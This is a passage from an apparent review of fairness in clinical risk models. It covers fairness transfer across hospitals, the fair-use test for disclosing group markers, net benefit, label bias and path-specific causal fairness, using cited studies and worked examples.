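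The models' overall accuracy in Boston carried over well to other sites, but their fairness often did not. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and group marker, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In another three, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere. Choosing the model with the smallest fairness gap in Boston was therefore a poor way to get a fair model for other sites. Models whose internal representation contained the least information about the patient's group had smaller fairness gaps elsewhere, on average.

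This is the best evidence that what a model learns about group membership can be unreliable at another hospital. It applies less directly to a recorded field, which a developer can see and remove. The results for race outside the training hospital also come from a single hospital, because only the Boston and Stanford images came with patients' race. Models with smaller gaps between groups in missed illness were sometimes less equally calibrated, so they were not fairer by every measure.

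Shifts can occur even between wards of the same hospital. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) predicted long stays in a Boston hospital's general intensive care units, then adjusted the predictions to equalise error rates between age groups. The adjustment reduced the gap in accuracy between age groups from 7 to 0.8 percentage points in those units, but widened it to 11.4 points in the hospital's cardiac units.

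### Recalibrating, pooling and choosing stable inputs

The simplest response is to correct the model with local data. *From bedside to bench* recommends considering recalibration, updating or a separate version for a population in which the inputs relate differently to the outcome. But recalibrating all the predictions together does not correct a marker whose link to the outcome has changed. In the invented example, the model that uses language predicts an average risk of 10.4% at B, where the true average is 8%. Multiplying every prediction by 8/10.4 corrects the average, but minority-language speakers still get 15.4%, nearly twice their true risk, and everyone else now gets 6.2%, which is too low. The hospital would offer follow-up to the same people as before.

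Hospital B would have to recalibrate the model separately for each language group, or set separate thresholds, as *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* proposes for subgroups in a model of prolonged opioid use. Either remedy requires a record of each patient's language and enough patients in each group. With 1,000 speakers of a language and 80 complications among them, B could estimate the correction well, but with 40 speakers it could not.

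Retraining the whole model locally does not guarantee fairness either. When Röösli and colleagues retrained their model at Stanford, the AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.87, but the gap for Medicaid patients returned and the one for Black patients appeared to widen. The test set was small, so these changes are uncertain.

Training on several hospitals helps most with rare categories, because it adds patients. Singh and colleagues combined hospitals into four regions and trained each model on about three times as many patients. The typical gap in missed deaths more than halved, from 9.3 to 4.0 percentage points, though they rightly conclude that pooling did not remove the disparities. Larger test sets probably explain part of the improvement, since they leave less room for chance.

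If a marker predicts different risks at different hospitals, a single coefficient fitted to their pooled data will be wrong for some of them. If a developer combined data from hospitals A and B without recording age, the model would predict a 14% risk for minority-language speakers at both, which is 6 points too low at A and 6 points too high at B. With data from both hospitals, though, the developer can estimate the language coefficient separately at each, see that it varies, and look for the reason before anyone uses the model elsewhere.

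Another approach is to use only inputs whose link to the outcome is the same across hospitals. A set of inputs *V* is stable if P<sub>A</sub>(*Y* | *V*) = P<sub>B</sub>(*Y* | *V*). In the example, language alone fails this test, but age alone passes, and so do age and language together. Stability therefore has to be judged for the whole set of inputs, since a marker that looks unstable by itself may become harmless once a better measure is added.

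The condition is often too strict for real records. In the intensive care example of Schrouff and colleagues, the reason for admission affected nearly everything and was missing from the data, so this method would have left no usable inputs. Their statistical tests can detect an unstable link but cannot prove that a link is stable, especially in small samples. Dropping an unstable marker can also do harm in hospitals where the marker works. If the records did not include age, dropping the marker to protect hospital B would eliminate all of the net benefit at hospital A.

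A stable link between a marker and an outcome is not always a good reason to keep the marker. If most hospitals fail to provide interpreters, the language coefficient may transfer well between them and still reflect harm that they could prevent.

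## Testing whether each group gains from disclosing its marker

Patients who tell a hospital their language or religion could reasonably expect more accurate predictions in return. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) test for this with a condition they call fair use. A model satisfies it if no group would get better predictions by withholding or misstating its marker.

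Developers train two models on the same records, one with the marker and one without. They then calculate each group's error rate on patients whom neither model saw in training. For Tamil speakers, for example, they run the model that has a language field with the field set to "Tamil", and then run the model without the field. They also rerun the first model on the same patients with the field changed to "English", and then to each of the other languages on the list.

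Let *R*<sub>g</sub>(*h*<sub>g</sub>) be the error rate of group *g* with its own marker, *R*<sub>g</sub>(*h*<sub>0</sub>) its error rate under the model without markers, and *R*<sub>g</sub>(*h*<sub>g′</sub>) its error rate with the marker of another group, *g*′. For every pair of groups, fair use requires

*R*<sub>g</sub>(*h*<sub>g</sub>) ≤ *R*<sub>g</sub>(*h*<sub>0</sub>)

*R*<sub>g</sub>(*h*<sub>g</sub>) ≤ *R*<sub>g</sub>(*h*<sub>g′</sub>)

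A group's error with its own marker must be no higher than with no marker (the paper calls this rationality) and no higher than with any other group's marker (envy-freeness). Otherwise, the group would get more accurate predictions if its members left the field blank or reported another group's marker.

The error under another group's marker matters even if patients report their own marker truthfully. Some patients in the Toronto audit preferred another language but had "English" in their record. A model that uses the language field would treat them as English speakers, and *R*<sub>g</sub>(*h*<sub>g′</sub>) shows how much accuracy they would lose.

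Error rates in a sample vary by chance, so the paper adds a significance test. The test assumes that disclosure does not raise the group's error, and reports a violation only if the data give strong evidence that it does. (The signs in the printed formula are reversed, but the text is clear.) Six groups require 6 comparisons against disclosing no marker and 30 against disclosing another group's marker. Disclosure will look harmful in some of these by chance, so the paper recommends correcting for the number of tests.

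Fair use concerns group averages, so a model can satisfy it while some members of a group get worse predictions. It also assumes that patients want accurate predictions. In a polar decision, such as ranking candidates for a donor organ, a patient may prefer an error that raises their rank.

### Older women and sleep apnoea

Most of the paper's experiments use age and sex as markers, and none uses language or religion. One model screens for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The table shows how adding age and sex changed its errors. The last column is calculated from the percentages.

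| Group | Patients | Error without age and sex | Error with age and sex | Change in wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% | −5 |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% | +1 |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% | −4 |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% | −1 |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% | +3 |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% | −5 |
| All | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% | −11 |

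Adding age and sex to the model reduced overall error from 20.4% to 19.4%, so a developer who looked only at the overall figure would keep both markers. But it raised error from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60, and also raised it for men under 30.

These errors were measured on the training data, where extra inputs usually make a model look better than it is, so a loss there must have a cause other than overfitting. Suriyakumar and colleagues report that the same losses appear in the test data.

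### How more information can make predictions worse

In theory, extra information should never make decisions worse. The economist Charles Manski makes this argument about race in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021). A doctor who knows the true risk for patients with the same clinical facts and the same race can decide at least as well as one who knows only the clinical facts, because the first doctor can always ignore race. The argument holds whether or not race causes the illness.

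But hospitals have fitted models, not true risks, and a model's form limits which patterns it can represent. If the form is too simple for the real pattern, the model is misspecified. For example, a simple model usually adds one fixed amount to the score for being young and another for being a woman, so it can't represent a risk that depends on the combination of age and sex.

The paper illustrates this with 101 invented patients. All 25 young men and all 25 older women have a disease, while none of the 24 young women and 27 older men do. Without markers, the model does best by predicting "no disease" for everyone, which is wrong for 50 patients.

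With markers, the score is *a* for an older man, *a* + *b* for a young man and *a* + *c* for an older woman, and the model predicts disease if the score is above zero. The model is right about these three groups only if *a* is negative and the other two scores are positive. A young woman's score is *a* + *b* + *c*, which equals (*a* + *b*) + (*a* + *c*) − *a*. All three terms are positive, so the model wrongly predicts disease for all 24 young women. Training still selects this model because it reduces total errors from 50 to 24.

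A language field could cause the same problem. Suppose elderly patients and speakers of a minority language both have a raised risk on average, but elderly speakers of that language mostly live with relatives who notice problems early. A model that adds one amount for age and another for language would overstate the risk for elderly speakers.

Developers can add a separate term for each combination of markers or train a separate model for each group, but both remedies need enough patients in every group. Even then, a group may not gain from disclosing its marker. If a model can use only one of two laboratory tests, for example, developers will usually pick the one that reduces total error most, and a small group for which the other test works better may gain nothing. A model can also satisfy fair use where it was built but violate it at a hospital where one group's outcome rate is different.

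### Six clinical datasets and one test of race

Suriyakumar and colleagues looked for violations in six clinical datasets, including ones on sleep apnoea, heart disease and deaths in intensive care. The markers were age and sex in five datasets, and age and HIV status in the sixth. In four of the six, at least one group had a statistically significant increase in error with the most common kind of model, a logistic regression that adds a fixed amount for each marker.

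This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the researchers used a 10% significance level and each dataset had four or six groups. Without a correction for multiple tests, chance alone would produce at least one apparent violation of rationality in a third to a half of such datasets.

On test data, adding the markers to the standard model slightly raised total error on four datasets, left it unchanged on one and lowered it by 0.3 percentage points on the sixth. Training a separate model for each group lowered total error on five of the six, by as much as 7 points, but in the worst case it raised one group's error by 23.3 points. No method was best on every dataset. In one dataset, adding a term for each combination of age and sex removed a violation for older men but created one for older women.

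The paper's only test of race used 2,066 intensive care patients who needed continuous dialysis, about half of whom died. Adding sex and race lowered the overall error in predicting death by 1.4 points, but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 points for men who were neither Black nor White. The error for this last group would have been 5.6 points lower if the men had reported any other race.

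The researchers call both increases statistically significant, but the test set had only about 413 patients in six groups. In a group of average size, 2.7 points is fewer than two patients. The paper also gives the range of gains as −5.2 to 6.8 points in the text but −2.7 to 8.1 in the table. It suggests that the hospital could stop asking men their race and reduce total error by 1%, which is hard to reconcile with the table's gain of 8.1 points for White men. The example shows how to run the test but provides little evidence on whether race belongs in the model.

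The worst result in the table is for Black women. The model with markers was wrong about 55.5% of them, which is worse than a coin toss but better than the model without markers. A separate model for Black women cut their error by more than 30 points. A model can therefore pass the fair use test for a group and still perform very badly for it, because the test compares the group's error only with what the same group would get from the alternatives.

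### Letting patients decide

If some groups gain from disclosure and others lose, a hospital could let each patient choose whether to disclose. *Participatory Personalization in Classification* (Joren, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes prediction systems that offer this choice. Patients who decline get predictions at least as accurate, on average, as those of a model trained without markers. The systems request a marker only if disclosing it should improve accuracy for that group, and they show the expected gain before the patient answers.

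To build such a system, developers train a pool of models, some without markers, some with them and some for a single group. They assign the best available model to each possible set of answers, including no answer. Then they use separate data to test whether each answer improves accuracy, and remove those that don't.

One version predicts death in intensive care and lets patients disclose their HIV status and then their age. For an HIV-positive patient aged 30 or over, disclosing age reduces the expected error by 21.5 points. Younger HIV-positive patients gain nothing from disclosing their age, so the system drops that option. This avoids a pointless question, but it also means that silence can reveal a patient's age group, a problem the paper does not discuss. If nearly all the older patients answer, a patient who stays silent is probably young. Similarly, if only Jehovah's Witnesses gained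 from stating their religion, silence would suggest that a patient was not one.

On all six datasets tested, the systems had a lower total error than the standard model with markers. Most of the improvement came from using several models, and little from letting patients decline to disclose their markers. In the sleep apnoea data, the standard model was wrong 29.1% of the time. Letting patients decline lowered this to 28.9%, and using several models lowered it to 24.1%. In data on intensive care patients with heart failure severe enough to cause shock, the error fell from 21.4% to 10.2%. The markers there were age, sex and race, and the system requested 83.3% of the marker information. In similar data from MIMIC-III, one group still did significantly worse by disclosing.

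The researchers assumed that people disclose a marker whenever it improves their prediction, but did not observe real patients making this choice. They left it to later studies to test how patients respond to a message about expected gains. People who decline to answer may also differ from those who answer. In MIMIC-III, patients with unknown race died more often than others, so a model that is accurate on average could easily be less accurate for those who leave the field blank.

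Joren and colleagues found that guessing a missing marker from the patient's other data can badly reduce accuracy. With one standard model, the error rose from 20.7% when patients disclosed their markers to 29.4% when they were guessed. Entering "English" at registration for everyone who doesn't answer is a cruder guess of the same kind.

### Too few patients to tell

The 2.6-point loss for women over 60 in the apnoea data comes from 123 patients. Whether it is real depends on how often the two models differ, since patients for whom both are right or both are wrong contribute nothing to the comparison. Suppose that exactly one of the models is right for 10% of the women. The standard error of the difference is then

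√(0.10 / 123) = 0.029, or about 2.9 percentage points.

The loss is smaller than its standard error. A 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 3, so the data can't show whether disclosure hurts or helps these women. The marker might have turned about eight correct predictions wrong and corrected five wrong ones. If it made no real difference, chance would produce a split at least that unfavourable 29% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 2.6 points, a hospital would need data on about 1,160 women over 60.

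Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, derive a limit that applies to any statistical test of this kind. They calculate the lowest possible chance of a wrong conclusion, averaging false alarms and missed effects, when developers want to know whether every group gains by at least ε. A value of 50% is no better than tossing a coin. For yes-or-no predictions and groups of equal size, keeping that chance at or below *v* requires at least this many patients in each group:

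*m* = ln(1 + 4 × 2<sup>*k*</sup> × (1 − 2*v*)²) / ln(1 + ε²)

Here *k* is the number of yes-or-no markers, so there are 2<sup>*k*</sup> groups. With one marker, a gain of 1 percentage point and a 25% chance of a wrong conclusion, which is a lenient standard, *m* is about 11,000. This assumes the worst case, where for every patient exactly one of the two models is right. If that is true for only 10% of patients, ε² becomes ε²/0.10 by the same reasoning, and the minimum falls to about 1,100. Most hospitals still have far fewer Tamil speakers than that in their test data.

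Checking that every group gains from disclosing its markers quickly gets harder as the number of markers grows. In *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, Paes, Long and colleagues (2022) show that with 19 or more yes-or-no markers, nobody could reliably verify that every group benefits, even with data on 8 billion people. Nineteen markers define 524,288 groups, which leaves an average of about 15,000 people in each.

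Cornelis and colleagues applied their limit to a model that predicts whether a patient in MIMIC-III will stay longer than three days. Adding age and race lowered the error by 0.6 points for older White patients and 0.4 for younger ones. It raised the error by 0.3 points for older non-White patients and 2.2 for younger ones. They found that even with 13,337 test patients, any test for gains of 0.2 points would be wrong at least 40% of the time. They suggest the developer would probably keep the model without markers.

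That limit concerns a very small gain, and a loss of 2.2 points is easier to detect. The group included 696 younger non-White patients. If the models differed in correctness for 10% of them, the standard error would be 1.2 points. The loss would then be nearly twice the standard error, which is a warning sign but well short of proof.

Testing was easier when the model predicted length of stay in days, because an error measured in days contains more information about each patient than a right or wrong answer. All four groups appeared to gain, and the minimum chance of a wrong conclusion was below 5%. Developers with few patients in a group could probably get more from their data by scoring the predicted probabilities directly instead of first turning them into yes or no.

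When the data can't settle whether a group gains from disclosing a marker, the decision depends on whether the rule requires proof of harm or proof of benefit. The fair-use test requires proof of harm, so it would leave age and sex in the apnoea model. The systems of Joren and colleagues require proof of benefit, so they would not request these markers from women over 60. For a sensitive marker such as religion, requiring proof of benefit seems the better rule, because patients who disclose it give up some privacy even if the prediction doesn't change.

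### What a changed decision is worth

Fair use treats all errors alike, but missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. Net benefit takes this into account by giving false positives a weight that depends on the threshold. For *n* patients and a threshold *t*,

net benefit = (true positives / *n*) − (false positives / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

The threshold is the risk at which treatment is just worthwhile. If doctors offer statins above a risk of 7.5%, the harm of an unnecessary treatment counts as 7.5/92.5, or 0.081, of the benefit of a necessary one.

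Suppose a model flags 1,000 of 10,000 people, and 120 of those flagged would have had a heart attack or stroke. Its net benefit is 120 − 880 × 0.081, or 48.6 per 10,000. Adding a marker replaces 50 flagged people who have a 7% risk with 50 who have an 8% risk. The expected number of true positives rises from 120 to 120.5, and the net benefit rises to 49.2. The marker changes the decision for 100 people, but the gain is small because their risks are all close to 7.5%, where treatment makes little difference.

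The same thing happens with real patients. In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) took three American risk models that include race and ethnicity. They made a race-free version of each by averaging the predictions a person would get as a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian patient, weighted by how common each group is among people with the same other risk factors. They calculated net benefit as 1 for each correct treatment minus *t* for every person treated, which is the formula above multiplied by 1 − *t*.

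| Decision | Threshold | Same decision with or without race | Net benefit per 10,000 without race | Gain from adding race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statins to prevent heart disease | 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Drugs to prevent breast cancer | 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| CT scan for lung cancer | 2.0% | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

On this scale, treating someone with a risk *r* is worth *r* − *t*. A gain of 2.0 per 10,000, spread over the 2% of people whose statin decision changed, means their risks were on average about 1 percentage point from the threshold. No racial or ethnic group gained more than 17 per 10,000 for any of the diseases.

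An earlier analysis, *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023), found that including race was worth about $7.77 per person for Asian Americans, $1.60 for White Americans and almost nothing for Black and Hispanic Americans.

These results are compatible with the lung-screening study by Landy and colleagues, in which removing race cut the number of eligible African Americans by 39%. That percentage refers only to people above the threshold, while Coots and colleagues count everyone. The African Americans who lost eligibility were also, on average, only slightly above the threshold.

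Coots and colleagues assumed that the models with race were exactly right, so adding race could only help. A model retrained without race, perhaps with new inputs, might also lose less than their averaged version. Both choices favour including race, which makes the finding of small gains more convincing. But the analysis assumes that treatment is worth the same for everyone, and the gain could be larger if some groups benefit more from early detection. Among 100 million adults, even a gain of 2.0 per 10,000 is equivalent to 20,000 correct treatments without their costs.

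Manski argues that using race can only improve decisions, but his argument doesn't establish by how much. He accepts that some patients may dislike the use of race and still agree to it if the health benefit is large enough. If the benefit is only 2 per 10,000, even a slight objection shared by most patients could outweigh it.

The gain is much larger when a resource is scarce. Coots and colleagues imagined that only people with a risk above 12%, the riskiest quarter, could get statins. Including race then raised the net benefit for Black patients by about 80 per 10,000, from a baseline of about 533. Statins are still worthwhile at a risk of 7.5% or more, so a person with a 13% risk who narrowly misses out loses 5.5 points of expected benefit, compared with almost nothing for someone who narrowly misses out when statins aren't scarce. So the case for including race is strongest when treatment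 is rationed, which is also when its use is most contested.

### A children's infection calculator

Net benefit puts a single value on each correct decision. A fuller analysis models the steps of testing and treatment and assigns a value to every possible outcome. In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) did this for UTICalc, a calculator that estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection in feverish children under two. It recommends collecting urine through a catheter, which is uncomfortable, if the estimated risk is above 2%. It then recommends antibiotics if the risk is above 5% after the urine test.

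The 2018 version used race as an input, coded as Black or not. The 2022 version replaced it with fever duration and history of urinary infection. Among children with an infection, the gap between the shares of Black and other children flagged fell from 44 to 14 percentage points. Average expected utility, the value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, hardly changed (from 0.9504 to 0.9499). The researchers conclude that fairer predictions did not lead to fairer outcomes.

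Many more decisions changed than in the study by Coots and colleagues.

| | Catheter newly recommended | Catheter no longer recommended | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black children | 27 | 7 | 78 |
| Other children | 8 | 35 | 137 |

The new version changed the recommendation for 26% of the children. It also added two inputs, so removing race accounts for only part of the change.

The conclusion about outcomes is much less secure because it depends on how the researchers valued them. They used medical bills, so pain and kidney damage count only if they lead to a charge. They then squared the difference between each bill and $1,117.50, and treated smaller results as better. A healthy child who avoids the catheter costs $900, which is $217.50 from that figure. A healthy child who has the catheter and no antibiotics costs $1,323.67, which is $206.17 from it. Under this formula, an unnecessary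 catheter is slightly better than none, so it is unsurprising that large changes in who gets a catheter had almost no effect on the result.

The study also calculated outcomes from each version's own predictions, not from what happened to the children. A version that predicts fewer infections in a group will therefore tend to predict better outcomes for that group. Under the 2018 version, Black children had a slightly higher expected utility than other children. Comparing expected utility is still sensible, but it requires observed outcomes and values that patients or parents would recognise.

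### When the label is biased

Both fair use and net benefit compare predictions with recorded outcomes, so neither can detect label bias. In the invented depression model, for example, 20% of patients in both language groups have depression, but doctors diagnose it in 18% of the majority group and 12% of the minority group. The table shows the minority group's predicted risk under the three versions in the fair-use test, and how far each prediction is from the diagnosed and true rates.

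| Language entry | Predicted risk | Distance from diagnosed rate (12%) | Distance from true rate (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority language | 12% | 0 points | 8 points |
| None (masked model) | 15% | 3 points | 5 points |
| Majority language | 18% | 6 points | 2 points |

The model passes the test when its predictions are compared with diagnoses, because patients in the minority group get the most accurate predictions by disclosing their language. But if the predictions are compared with whether patients actually have depression, disclosing their language gives this group the least accurate predictions, and misreporting it would give them the most accurate ones.

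Net benefit also gives the wrong answer. At its threshold of 14%, the hospital would invite only the majority group if it used the model with the language field, but everyone if it used the masked model. The table assumes 1,000 patients in each group.

| Outcome used to count true positives | Net benefit with language | Net benefit without language |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed depression | 180 − 820 × 14/86 = 47 | 300 − 1,700 × 14/86 = 23 |
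| True depression | 200 − 800 × 14/86 = 70 | 400 − 1,600 × 14/86 = 140 |

The language field appears to double the net benefit in the hospital's own records, but actually halves it. A larger sample would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

Suriyakumar et al. and Coots et al. both acknowledge this limitation. A hospital that suspects label bias should first check the true outcome in a random sample of patients. In this example, the hospital could assess about 680 minority-language patients to estimate their true rate of depression to within 3 percentage points, which is precise enough to show that 12% is far too low.

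## Choosing features by cause and purpose

The reason a language field predicts an outcome often determines which remedy will work, though a hospital can run the fair-use test and calculate net benefit without knowing that reason. In *Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Natural Language Processing*, Anadria, Giachanou and colleagues (2024) found 24 studies that tested the fairness of models working on clinical text. In most of them, the researchers gave no reason for their choice of fairness measure or remedy. Anadria and colleagues advise finding the source of a bias before trying to correct it.

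### Drawing the causes

A causal diagram is a set of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second, even if everything else in the diagram stayed the same. A path is any route along the arrows, whichever way they point. Suppose a hospital wants to predict complications after discharge and trains its model on recorded complications. At least three paths could link a patient's language to the record:

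- language → missed communication → complication → recorded complication
- language → undone test → recorded complication
- language ← migration history → age → complication → recorded complication

On the first path, a patient misunderstands the discharge instructions, takes the wrong dose and falls ill. On the second, a doctor who can't get a clear history doesn't order a test, so a complication goes unrecorded. The third path starts with an arrow pointing towards language. If most of a city's Russian speakers arrived decades ago, their migration history explains why they tend to be old. Learning English would not change their age, so language predicts age without causing it.

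Missed communication is a mediator, a variable through which one thing affects another. Migration history is a confounder, a common cause that links two things even if neither affects the other. Comparing patients of the same age blocks only the third path. People usually can't tell from the records alone which way an arrow points or whether one is missing, so they have to draw the diagram from what they know about the hospital.

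A hypothetical example shows why the paths matter. Majority-language patients have an 8% risk of a complication, and the hospital records all of their complications. Among minority-language patients, greater age adds 5 percentage points and missed communication adds 6, so their true risk is 19%. But the hospital records complications in only 15% of them, because some tests are not done. If a model includes language but not age or any measure of communication or testing, it therefore predicts a 15% risk for these patients.

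### Allowing some paths and blocking others

In path-specific fairness, people decide which causal paths may affect a prediction, and developers then try to remove the effect of the others. The right choice of paths depends on the purpose of the prediction.

| Purpose | Paths allowed | Predicted risk for minority-language patients |
|---|---|---|
| None specified (ordinary model) | Age, missed communication, undone tests | 15% |
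| Offering extra follow-up | Age, missed communication | 19% |
| Judging the hospital's results | Age | 13% |

For follow-up, the hospital needs the true risk, whatever its cause, so it blocks only the path that distorts the record. An inspector judging the hospital needs the complication rate these patients would have if communication were good. The true rate is 6 points higher, and the inspector can hold the hospital responsible for the difference. Deleting the language field would give neither figure.

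Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues (2026), in *A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data*, turned this idea into a general procedure. They sort the variables into four sets: the group marker, the outcome, the clinical record, and background factors such as other demographic details, earlier illnesses and the number of visits per year. This gives three effects to estimate. The indirect effect of the marker passes through the clinical record. The spurious effect comes from background factors that are associated with the marker. The direct effect is whatever remains when the marker changes and the clinical record does not:

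direct effect = P(*Y*<sub>1, *W*(0)</sub>) − P(*Y*<sub>0</sub>)

The first term is the chance of the outcome if a patient belonged to group 1 but had the clinical record, *W*, that they would have had in group 0. The second is the chance of the outcome if they belonged to group 0.

The procedure has five steps. First, developers choose the outcome, marker and background factors. Second, they estimate the three effects in the records. Third, they train an ordinary model and look for the same effects in its predictions. Fourth, they decide which effects to reduce, drawing on what researchers know about unequal diagnosis and treatment of the disease. Finally, they try several remedies and compare the resulting models' accuracy and remaining effects.

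Kashyap and colleagues applied the procedure to four diseases. For three of them they used the records of about 5.3 million patients at a large urban medical centre, and for schizophrenia, bills for 25 million Medicaid patients in 11 states. The table gives the direct effects in percentage points. A positive figure means a higher chance of diagnosis, or of being flagged by the model, for men or for Black patients.

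| Disease | Groups compared | Direct effect in the records | Direct effect in the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Men and women | 0.3 | 7.3 |
| Lupus | Men and women | −0.2 | −3.8 |
| Type 2 diabetes | Black and White patients | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Schizophrenia | Black and White patients | 1.8 | 12.0 |

The researchers conclude that ordinary models make existing biases worse. Part of the increase probably comes from how they measured bias. They turned each predicted risk into a yes or no, using the threshold that gave the best combination of sensitivity and specificity. For a rare disease, such a threshold usually flags far more people than will ever be diagnosed. If doctors diagnose 1.5% of men and 1% of women, and a model flags 30% of men and 20% of women, the ratio stays the same but the gap grows from 0.5 to 10 percentage points.

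No remedy was best for all four diseases. Doctors overdiagnose schizophrenia in Black patients, so for that disease the researchers concentrated on removing the direct effect of race. They selected inputs that predicted well and differed little between Black and White patients, and the AUC hardly changed (0.758 against 0.759). The AUC fell more for diabetes, where the best model with neither a direct nor an indirect effect of race scored 0.689, compared with 0.743 for the most accurate model, which kept both. Simply selecting inputs sometimes worked better than using methods designed for causal fairness.

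The results for models trained without race and gender cast doubt on all of these estimates. The direct effect of gender in such a model should be zero by definition, because the model's prediction can't change when only the patient's gender changes. But the researchers reported a direct effect of 5.8 points for heart attack and −8.9 points for lupus, the latter larger than in the model that did use gender. This is probably because they held only the most predictive clinical inputs constant, and so counted differences that passed through the other inputs as direct. These errors are as large as most of the effects in the table. The indirect effects are even harder to interpret, because the paper's formula and its totals give them opposite signs.

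The researchers had reduced the number of inputs because this made their estimates of the direct effect more accurate. In simulated data with 750 clinical inputs and 10,000 patients, the estimates were wrong by 79% on average. Keeping only the most predictive fifth of the inputs lowered the error to 46%. With 100,000 patients, it lowered the error from 32% to 11%. Few hospitals have 100,000 patients who speak any one minority language.

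The method also assumes that no unrecorded factor, such as income, distorts the comparison, and that the number of visits can stand in for many such factors. The data can't confirm either assumption. Kashyap and colleagues treat visits as background, but if patients come less often because staff treat their group badly, the spurious effect will include harm done to the group.

None of the four models used language or religion as the marker under study. The four sets would be too coarse for language, because missed communication and tests that were never done would both fall under the clinical record. Developers who wanted to allow one and block the other would need to measure each separately.

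### Replacing a marker by its cause

If a hospital can measure what lies between the marker and the outcome, it can often use that measure instead. Let *D* be the direct measure, *Z* the marker and *X* the other inputs. The marker has become unnecessary for prediction if

P(*Y* | *X*, *D*, *Z*) = P(*Y* | *X*, *D*)

Developers add the direct measure and check whether the marker still improves predictions for new patients. If it does, either the marker is also linked to the outcome in some other way or the direct measure is inaccurate. The table lists some replacements for markers and how they can fail.

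| Marker | Why it predicts | Direct measure | How the measure can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | Refusal of blood | "Declines red cells" | The patient changes their mind |
| Religion | Fasting with diabetes | "Plans to fast" | Staff ask only patients they assume to be Muslim |
| Language | Missed communication | "Interpreter needed", and whether one was present | Staff overestimate how much the patient understands |
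| Language | Undone tests | Whether staff did the test | It doesn't show what a missing test would have found |

The gain can be large. In the New York maternity study, a model that relied on religion would have missed two-thirds of the patients who refused blood products.

Older records often lack these fields, in which case a hospital has to collect them for a year or more before it can train a model on them. Some facts, such as a patient's refusal of blood transfusions, are useful to doctors immediately, even without a model.

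Poverty, poor housing and lack of transport are harder to record for each patient, so researchers often use figures for the area where the patient lives. Yang, Kwak and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction*, tested such figures in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. They linked patients' zip codes to three public databases covering income, education, housing, transport and other local conditions. The study included 42,665 intensive care patients who had stayed in hospital for at least three days. They trained three kinds of model to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and death within a year.

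The area data did not improve the AUC for any of the three outcomes. Used alone, they gave an AUC below 0.60. In a second dataset, from more than 35 hospitals across the United States, the AUC for readmissions was 0.60 with or without the area data.

Adding the databases sometimes improved calibration. For deaths in hospital, adding one of them to the full medical record reduced the average calibration error from 0.11 to 0.03 and the false positive rate from 9% to 4%, though the model also missed more deaths.

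Yang and colleagues also looked at diabetic patients and four subgroups of them, including those who did not speak English. For each, they made 27 comparisons of calibration with and without area data.

| Diabetic patients | Calibration significantly better | Calibration significantly worse |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 2 |
| Black | 2 | 3 |
| Over 75 | 3 | 0 |
| Women | 1 | 0 |
| Non-English-speaking | 3 | 1 |

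The researchers found 15 significant differences in 135 comparisons, but chance alone would produce about seven at the 5% significance level they used. The benefit for patients who did not speak English is therefore possible but far from certain. For Black patients, calibration got worse slightly more often than it got better.

Area data are a crude measure of one person's life. One of the databases had only 56 distinct sets of values, so thousands of patients with very different incomes shared the same figures. Yang and colleagues expect facts about individuals to predict better, and cite earlier studies in which they did. But such facts are scarce. In the second dataset, fewer than 15% of participants had completed the survey on their living conditions.

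The area data were more useful for auditing. The readmission model raised more false alarms for patients from low-income areas or areas where many people commuted by public transport. A hospital can respond by offering lifts to appointments, an option it would be less likely to identify from an audit by race alone.

### What patients accept

Patients may not want a model to use a direct measure, even if it is accurate. In 2018, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues proposed a way to measure process fairness, which concerns how a decision is made and not only its results. A model's process fairness is the share of people who accept all its inputs. They asked people which inputs were fair to use in criminal justice, and counted how many would accept an input if it made predictions more accurate, or if it widened the gap between groups.

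Adibi and Sadatsafavi describe an international survey in which 75.3% of people were comfortable with race or ethnicity as an input and 47.1% with a postcode. A medical model that used both would be acceptable to at most about 47.1% of them, and the share could be as low as 22.4% if nobody rejected both inputs. Replacing race with an area-based score would therefore make a model less acceptable to these respondents, and Yang's results suggest it might not make the model more accurate either.

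Explanations matter to patients. With a doctor explaining why the calculator used race, 87.9% of respondents were comfortable with it, and only 12.8% agreed that clinical decisions should never involve race or ethnicity. The survey had roughly equal numbers from ten racial and ethnic groups, so it does not represent the population of any one country. Adibi and Sadatsafavi also cite a nationally representative survey of 1,750 American adults, in which 79.8% wanted their doctor to use all available information, including race, and 20.1% wanted race left out. The wording may have favoured the first answer, since few people would want their doctor to ignore useful information.

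These results concern race, ethnicity and postcodes. Many people might well feel differently about religion, which some patients keep private, or about language, which most have to reveal to get care. A majority can also override the people most affected. If 2% of a hospital's patients belong to a religious minority and all of them object to a religion field, the field could still have 98% support.

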